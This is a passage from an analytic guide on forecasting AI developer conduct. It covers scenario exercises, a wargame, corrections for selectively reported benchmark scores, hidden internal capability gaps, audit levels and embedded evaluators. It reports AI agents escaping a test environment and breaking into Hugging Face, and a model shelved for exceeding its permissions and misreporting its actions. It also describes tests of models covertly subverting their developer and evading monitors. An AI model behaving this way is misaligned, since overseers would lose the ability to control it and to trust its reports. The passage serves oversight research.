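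The critic also wanted Chinese officials and researchers to be constantly present in American labs, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter objected that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm and could each run it in secret. The critic answered that his main aim was delay. The exchange shows how a detailed scenario can turn a general worry about cheating into a specific question about who would know what.

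Others in the discussion preferred a longer delay. The scenario includes a shorter sketch of a stricter option, Plan S, which one commenter described as an attempt to gain more than 25 years. An author agreed that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

Semafor's columnist objected that the plan reads like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. He also asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message would promote AI safety better. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more savvy people would turn it into something inspiring. His reply doesn't address the objection about world leaders, on which the group claims only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

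### Developer conduct in two sets of scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials to test their policies against. It scores each future from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. It gives no probabilities and leaves out any action by the UK government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes.

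The scenarios treat developers' behaviour as a result of other factors, not as one of the six uncertainties. In the two scenarios where AI progress slows, companies have less money and safety research suffers. In the Take-Off scenario, an arms race leads people to dismiss safety concerns. The leading American companies have joined a partnership with their government, and the public gets models about six months behind the best.

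Of the five scenarios, Take-Off has the fastest AI progress and the lowest security score. An official who reads all five will therefore never see careful developers making fast progress, and could conclude that speed alone causes the danger.

The Government Office for Science encourages officials to write more specific versions of its scenarios, so they can add details about how developers behave. In its Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies dominate the market and their systems are generally safe. A department could run this scenario twice, once with both companies giving British evaluators access before each release and once with both refusing. In the second run, the government would have little evidence that the systems were safe beyond the companies' assurances.

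The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gives developers a larger part. Its five scenarios, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, contain very different conduct:

| Scenario | What developers do |
|---|---|
| Plateau | In one ending, a company that normally publishes its models holds back the software that would turn its newest one into a reliable agent |
| Big AI | In one ending, three companies threaten to reduce or withdraw their services in Europe, and the EU weakens its planned rules |
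| Diplomacy | A company lets a US government body test its internal model and delays the release when asked; later, another calls for a pause that covers internal models too |
| Arms Race | Three companies join a secret government project, and most of their staff hear only vague lies about it |
| Take-off | The leading company stops releasing its best model and skips time-consuming safeguards, and a whistleblower becomes the target of a smear campaign |

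These scenarios are more useful than the British ones for thinking of things developers might do. But developers' conduct changes from one scenario to the next along with the technology and the politics, so the set doesn't show what cooperation alone would achieve. To find out, a forecaster could move the open company from Diplomacy into Take-off and change nothing else.

To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. It left out whether a leading company had crossed a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the required protections. The Centre thought this would mainly affect other factors, and was unsure whether the company would find a way to continue anyway. In February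 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, which suggests that the scenarios should have branched on this question.

The team also left out futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers and not because it thought those futures unlikely. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* says the team wanted starting points that were diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible. The number of the five scenarios that end badly therefore reflects the team's choices and is very little evidence about the risk.

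The set of scenarios can still help people choose between policies. For the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, evaluators rated more than forty policies for Europe and kept twenty that held up well across all five scenarios. One is to pay AI experts in government almost as much as companies do. This should help whether or not developers cooperate, because it improves the government's ability to check what developers say. Another is to promote the EU's code of practice for AI models as a global standard. Several big developers have signed the code, but its value depends much more on how they behave afterwards.

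### How Intelligence Rising works

In Intelligence Rising, four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort between projects on a map of future AI technologies. Teams commit to these choices without seeing the others' and may keep them secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology on the map is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, whether it is safe depends partly on a dice roll.

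Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which lasted four to five hours on average. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including students, think tanks, four groups from AI companies and two from insurers. In at least ten games, most players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, most were training to do so.

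Several patterns kept recurring:

- When all research was public, the companies almost always raced.
- Companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves until late in the game.
- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and in those that did, at least one team usually cheated.
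- Teams rarely made it a priority to audit the companies.

No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew about the dangers and the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. But the decision often came on the final turn, when a team that waited had no later turn in which to benefit, unlike a real company, which expects to exist the following year.

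The rules also contributed to some other patterns. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one privately whether it wanted to comply or cheat, which may have given some teams the idea of cheating. Government teams struggled to invent good regulations, but the study excludes later games in which the designers gave players a map of possible policies.

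Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they accept that they pushed the stories in particular directions. They regularly exchanged experiences, so their three accounts are not independent. They completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so words such as "usually" and "often" in their findings reflect what they remember rather than a count.

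### Why frequency in play isn't probability

Suppose all 43 games had reached the decision about deployment and no team had waited. By the usual statistical rule, we could be 95 per cent confident that teams would wait in fewer than 7 per cent of such games. But that limit applies only to games with the same rules and similar players and facilitators. Even another thousand games would not give an upper limit for how often a real company would wait.

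The choice of players matters because people act out what they believe about the company or country they represent. Players who think executives are reckless will play an executive recklessly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. About half of the games took place in Britain and none in China, so this finding is mostly evidence of what Western players think of the Chinese government. Players also varied widely in how they portrayed a new Republican president.

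Recruitment can greatly change the results of a role-play exercise. Suppose AI safety researchers keep an agreement in 40 per cent of games and business managers keep it in 70 per cent. The overall rate is 46 per cent if researchers play four-fifths of the games and 64 per cent if managers do. Neither figure is the chance that a developer would keep a real agreement. Using language models as players doesn't solve the problem, since the results then depend on the choice of model.

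Facilitators can have as much influence as players. In Intelligence Rising, they decide whether a secret project stays hidden, whether a government can nationalise a company and how safe an AI system is. A facilitator who thinks secret projects usually leak will run games in which cheating rarely succeeds, and players will learn to cheat less. To reduce this effect, organisers can write down the rules for such decisions in advance, rotate facilitators between groups and have someone else record the results.

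Comparisons between versions of a game are more trustworthy than the overall frequency of an outcome. Suppose an organiser randomly assigns 40 similar groups to two versions of a game, and only one version lets governments inspect the companies. If teams cheat in 14 of the 20 games without inspection and 6 of the 20 with it, inspection reduced cheating by 40 percentage points, give or take about 28. Real companies might cheat much more or less often than the teams in either version, but the organiser has some evidence that inspection discourages cheating.

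A single game can also reveal a move that the forecaster missed. For example, the team playing the developer might keep its promise to admit evaluators but move its riskiest research to a partner company that the evaluators can't enter. The forecaster should add this move to her branches even if only one team ever tries it. To estimate how likely it is, she should look at the developer's contracts with its partners and how well it has kept similar promises.

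## Correcting capability evidence that developers select

Many of the early signs in a forecaster's scenarios will be test results, and developers choose most of the results that outsiders see. The direction of the resulting bias depends on the test. High scores on general benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) attract customers and investors. But developers gain from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score may oblige them to add expensive safeguards or postpone a release.

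OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of puzzle benchmarks, calling Astra the best model it had tested. It also describes a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. Both results may be accurate, but a forecaster who suspects flattery should lower her estimate of Astra's capability and raise her estimate of how often it exceeds its authorised task. She should also check how many cases were tested, because zero in 100 would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3 per cent.

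Developers sometimes publish results that hurt them. Later the same month, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's planned successor had failed its safety tests. So the forecaster needs to estimate the size of the bias in each case, as well as its direction.

### Publishing the best of many versions

On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered multiple versions on the real site and gained an advantage even when the models were identical.

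Testing several versions of a model is ordinary product development, and releasing the one people like best may serve customers well. But that version's score misleads readers who don't know how many versions were tested.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each measured score is the true score plus a random error with standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54σ above the true score.

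| Versions tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

If σ is 3 points and the developer publishes a score of 74, the corrected estimate is 74 − 1.54 × 3 = 69.4. A better remedy is to test the winning version again on new questions, since any luck in its first score won't carry over.

Now suppose the test measures a dangerous ability, and a score of 50 would trigger new safeguards. A developer that publishes the lowest of ten scores reports 47. The same 4.6-point correction must now be added, which gives an estimate of 51.6. A forecaster who subtracted 4.6 from every published score would get 42.4 and conclude that the model was well below the threshold.

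If the versions differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true scores. The highest of ten measured scores then exceeds that version's true score by 1.54σ²/√(σ² + τ²) on average. With σ at 3 and τ at 4, the winner scores 7.7 points above the average version, of which 4.9 are real and 2.8 are luck, so the simple correction of 4.6 would be too large.

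Outsiders rarely know how many versions a developer tried, so the developer's record again affects how much they should correct its score. Suppose the forecaster in the running example thinks a cooperative developer would report a typical score and the other two types would report the best of ten. With σ at 3, the correction for a best-of-ten score is 4.6 points. She originally put a weight of 0.4 on those two types, so her average correction is 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.8 points. After the broken pledge, that weight rises to 0.77 and the average correction to 3.6 points.

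### Choosing the test software

A model takes a test through a harness, a program that shows it the task, passes on its answers and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how much the harness matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
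|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long conversations. It raised the best score by 37 points, and its best run was also cheaper. By comparison, picking the best of the six settings matters little with the Provider Adapter, because the best score of 99.9 is less than two points above that column's average.

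OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to keep working out the game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that testing with these features is fairer because it trains and sells its models with them.

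ARC Prize now publishes results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It keeps the Standard harness because giving every company the same minimal interface makes models easier to compare, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's Standard score of 7.8 per cent. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the same harness.

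The right harness also depends on the decision. To compare two companies' models, a forecaster should use the same harness for both. To judge whether a model is dangerous, she should use the strongest harness available, since the developer's staff and anyone who stole the model would do the same. A developer that reports high benchmark scores with its best harness and low danger scores with a basic one could therefore give accurate figures and still mislead her about how its model compares with others and how dangerous it is.

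### Seeing the questions in advance

OpenAI's model o3 set a record in December 2024 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that many people learned only afterwards that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set that Epoch kept back for independent tests.

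These accounts don't show that OpenAI cheated. In a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material, and OpenAI employees had publicly described the problems as "strongly held out". Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the reported score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on a holdout set that was still in development.

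Access to the problems can help a company even if it never trains on them. Its researchers can see which kinds of problem their models get wrong and choose training material or methods accordingly. If a model does much better on the problems the company has seen than on equally hard ones it hasn't, the difference is an estimate of how much access helped. Small holdout sets make this estimate imprecise. Suppose 50 of 300 problems are held out and a model solves about a quarter of the 300. A difference of up to about 13 percentage points between its scores on the two sets could easily be chance.

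The same problem can distort comparisons between companies. *How far behind are open models?* uses nine public and eight private benchmarks to estimate how far models that anyone can download lag behind the best closed ones. The lag is roughly 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on the private ones. This difference may arise because developers tune their models to questions they can see, although the private benchmarks may also test different skills. Someone who used only the public benchmarks would underestimate the lag by about four months.

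### Measures that only the developer can make

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that even a perfect public benchmark couldn't show how much AI is speeding up AI research, so the public needs direct evidence from within companies. One example is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the company's own measure of how far its models have taken over its research.

The direction of the bias is harder to guess here. A high figure could impress investors and strengthen Anthropic's case for pacing, but it could also alarm regulators. Outsiders can't recalculate such an index because they see neither the work nor the individual ratings, but they can check whether the method has stayed the same. If a company always overstates automation by half, a real rise from 10 to 20 per cent appears as a rise from 15 to 30, so the reported doubling is still correct. If the company changes its definition between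 the two dates, or has a newer model do the rating, even the trend may be wrong.

In November 2026, OpenAI published another internal measure, the pretraining loss of its base models (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures a model's errors in predicting text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

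This does not prove that AI has begun to speed up its own development. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once.

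A similar dispute concerns Anthropic. After their 11 weeks inside the company, METR's researchers found that AI was making development much faster. The blogger nostalgebraist replies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that public benchmark scores already show Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubling in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024. Both companies may have sped up when they adopted the same training method for reasoning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. So a forecaster can accept a company's figures for its rate of progress and still doubt its explanation for them.

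Loss is also an incomplete measure of progress. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and made the same point about what loss leaves out. If loss became the measure for pacing, a developer could stay within an agreed limit and truthfully report slow progress while its models improved quickly through later training.

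External evaluators can examine internal measures, but redactions like Anthropic's limit what readers of their reports can learn. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's report on Anthropic, METR was free to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's researchers add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. METR's conclusion is therefore better read as informed expert judgement than as a measurement.

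### How far ahead unreleased models are

The corrections so far apply to models that developers have described. The internal capability gap is the difference between a developer's best model and the best it has released or described. A forecaster can estimate this gap by multiplying the developer's lead time by the rate of progress. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If the best score on this index rises by 15 points a year and a developer's internal models are four months ahead of its public ones, the gap is 15 × 4/12 = 5 points.

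A developer may already have a capability that its public scores suggest is months away. Suppose its newest public model scores 150, scores rise by 1.25 points a month, and a dangerous capability appears at 153. Someone who looks only at public scores would expect the developer to reach that capability in 2.4 months. If the developer's internal models are four months ahead of its public ones, it reached the capability 1.6 months ago.

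Developers use models before releasing them. A revised version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as apparent examples. Testing can add further delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated comparison of public models, says that new measurements may appear some time after a release and that METR skips some models.

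The size of the gap in late 2026 is much less clear. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described unreleased models at both as far more powerful than the public ones. These people may know more than any outside forecaster, but they were anonymous, many were worried about safety, and their description does not quantify the gap.

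Published results provide firmer evidence. A verified proof, for example, is correct whatever the developer's motives for publishing it. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and its library Mathlib said they had formally verified the proof.

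A list of successes is also a selected sample. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems, and The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year. Three hundred solutions would be far more impressive from 400 attempts than from 40,000. Mathematics may also be unusual, because proofs are easier to check than most work.

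The few numerical clues to how far internal models lead public ones vary widely. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, examined METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found two internal ones that scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. At the chart's trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay assumes the models in each internal-public pair share the same pretraining. If so, the comparison leaves out any newer model Anthropic was already using, and Anthropic's full lead could be much longer.

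The loss figures for OpenAI include an internal model that is ahead of GPT-6.2, its newest public model. How much time such a gap represents depends heavily on the rate of progress. A difference of 0.03, for example, would represent about two months of progress at the 2026 rate but 16 months at the earlier rate.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a stronger model than the one it was selling. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), OpenAI shelved the model because it sometimes exceeded its permissions and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose its actions. Anyone who measured progress by counting releases would have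 seen none that October. Exame reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing the decision. If the new model was at least as capable, the shelving hid that progress for only weeks.

The gap may widen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that of 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. One predicted that companies would never release their largest models but would use them to train cheaper ones for customers. Public scores would then measure the cheaper models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) says that the unreleased models would still affect everyone else, because companies would use them to build later products.

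The evidence is too thin to support a single correction, so a range is better. If the lead is between one and six months and progress is between 15 and 29 points a year, the hidden gap is between about 1 and 15 points. Uncertainty about the lead also makes pacing harder, because rivals can't tell how late they would discover a breach.

A forecaster may need to correct the same company's scores both down and up. Suppose the company's best public model has a published score of 150. She attributes 2 of those points to selective reporting, so she estimates the model's score at 148. She also thinks the company's best internal model is 5 points ahead of the public one, so she estimates its score at 153.

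### Checklist for a reported score

- **Direction:** Would the developer prefer a high score or a low one? Correct the score the other way.
- **Selection:** How many versions, settings and attempts did it try? If it won't say, assume several.
- **Harness:** Did the models in a comparison use the same one? For a danger test, was it the strongest available?
- **Access:** Could the developer see the questions? Look for a result on a holdout set.
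- **Measurement:** Who produced the figure, has the method changed, and can anyone outside the company check it?
- **Date:** When did the developer finish the model, and what has it probably built since?
- **Omissions:** Which tests did it report for its last model but not for this one? Unless publishing would have been costly for other reasons, assume the missing results are unfavourable.

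## Evaluating a developer that may not cooperate fully

A forecaster who corrects a developer's published scores still relies on what the developer published. An external evaluator with inside access can also examine unpublished material, but usually under conditions the developer sets. So a reader of the evaluator's report has to judge how likely the evaluator was to find a serious problem, and how likely that problem was to appear in the report.

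### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit supports. In these audits, the auditor uses non-public information to check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and compares the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

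| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
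| AAL-3 | All the relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, closely enough to rule out any deception that matters | Almost nothing | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

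The time needed is harder to state in days, because a company's systems keep changing and a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to review slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, return after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to treat it as expired when those conditions change.

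An AAL-1 audit can find honest mistakes. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests, but a bug in its scoring program counted some harmful answers as refusals. An auditor who reruns the test can discover the error. If the developer instead gave the auditor a specially prepared model, rerunning the test will only confirm the false figure. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare the company's statements with its internal records and with what its staff say, which would make this deception harder. But a company determined to deceive might also falsify the records, and only AAL-4 is meant to rule that out.

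A more thorough audit takes more money and staff time, and may delay a release. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a developer has a serious problem, and finding it would avert a loss of $100 million. If deeper access raises the auditor's chance of finding such a problem from 0.4 to 0.8, the auditor would find it at 8 more developers out of every 100 on average, so the deeper access is worth up to $8 million per audit.

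Protection against deception is worth buying only if deception is fairly likely. Suppose an adversarial developer hides a serious problem half the time, a normal audit never finds it, and a deception-proof audit finds it 80 per cent of the time. The forecaster in the running example originally gave the adversarial type a weight of 0.1, so the deception-proof audit would have been worth an extra 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 million = $4 million. After the developer broke its pledge, the forecaster raised the weight to 0.31, and the same audit would be worth about $12 million extra. If it cost $10 million more than a normal audit, it would be worth buying only after the broken pledge.

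Nobody can sell her such an audit yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and early trials to make one possible. Their contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know auditing well but would also gain from more demand for it.

### Six days with the Hugging Face records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders examine its internal records of the attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. According to Mother Jones, they had only two days on site at first. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

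There was too much material for three people to read in that time. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were much worse than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later added that the agents' results often left out key details and were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators called their investigation "brief".

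The investigation was still useful. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, credits it with revealing the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. But the investigators knew from the start that something had gone wrong, and roughly when. An evaluator looking for a problem nobody has noticed must first decide where to look, and would probably find less in six days.

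### The September pledges

In his essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to employees. Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

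The 18 September announcement named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, with its AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly but thinks that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government funds.

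On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that for an embedded evaluator to be independent, AI developers should not own it, govern it or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025.

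METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. Some critics still doubt its independence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has pointed to its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. Even an unpaid evaluator depends on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes its findings can decline to invite it back.

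### What Anthropic has delivered

METR published its own proposals on 14 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. To assess unreleased models and work out the worst outcomes a developer's agents could plausibly cause, METR wanted roughly the same access to infrastructure and code, including training code, as an employee studying the same questions. To investigate an incident, METR proposed reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying whether training had encouraged the behaviour.

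Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day, 33 days after Amodei's essay. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

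Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Outsiders had reason to expect a less generous deal, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators published.

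Anthropic is developing three tiers of terms for evaluators, and METR's terms belong to the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before publishing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In mid-October the other partnerships were at an early stage. So Anthropic had kept its pledge fairly well for METR but had yet to give the other evaluators similar access.

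METR's report of 5 November on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a project that began well before the pledge and was separate from it, according to a post by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the published version lacks most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

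McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them partly on safety grounds, because the details would help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it would apply equally to many future reports. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator should show whether the new categories are narrow in practice or still let Anthropic remove most of the evidence for a conclusion.

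Staff numbers limit what METR can find even with full access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company. They would have an employee's volume of documents to read while also designing their own tests, so they would leave some things unreviewed. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Both could be right. Hiring more people may also be slow, as METR's head, Beth Barnes, has described struggling to find enough researchers in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

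### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from employees, so it matters whether employees feel free to talk. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood.

The researchers say OpenAI's reasons were pretexts. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies ever sharing any. Korbak says OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR but did not specify what he had done or put anything in writing. Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had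 been unable to get that access removed afterwards.

OpenAI attributed its firing of three safety researchers to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It later told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The three had written to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers. An OpenAI research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

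Public evidence cannot confirm either account, and METR declined to comment. Whichever account is true, the dismissals could make OpenAI's employees more guarded with evaluators. Employees who believe the researchers' account would fear punishment for talking, while those who believe the company's might still be unsure what counts as sensitive. The private interviews METR proposed would help with the fear of punishment, but staff also need written rules on what they can share.

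### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments.

| Assessor | What it will assess | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
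| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and probably also its monitoring systems | Versions of the model from that run, and records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, in order to debug and align them | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in Goodfire's words |

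Apollo has published the most detailed terms. It will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether hard tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the agreement limits Apollo to particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation.

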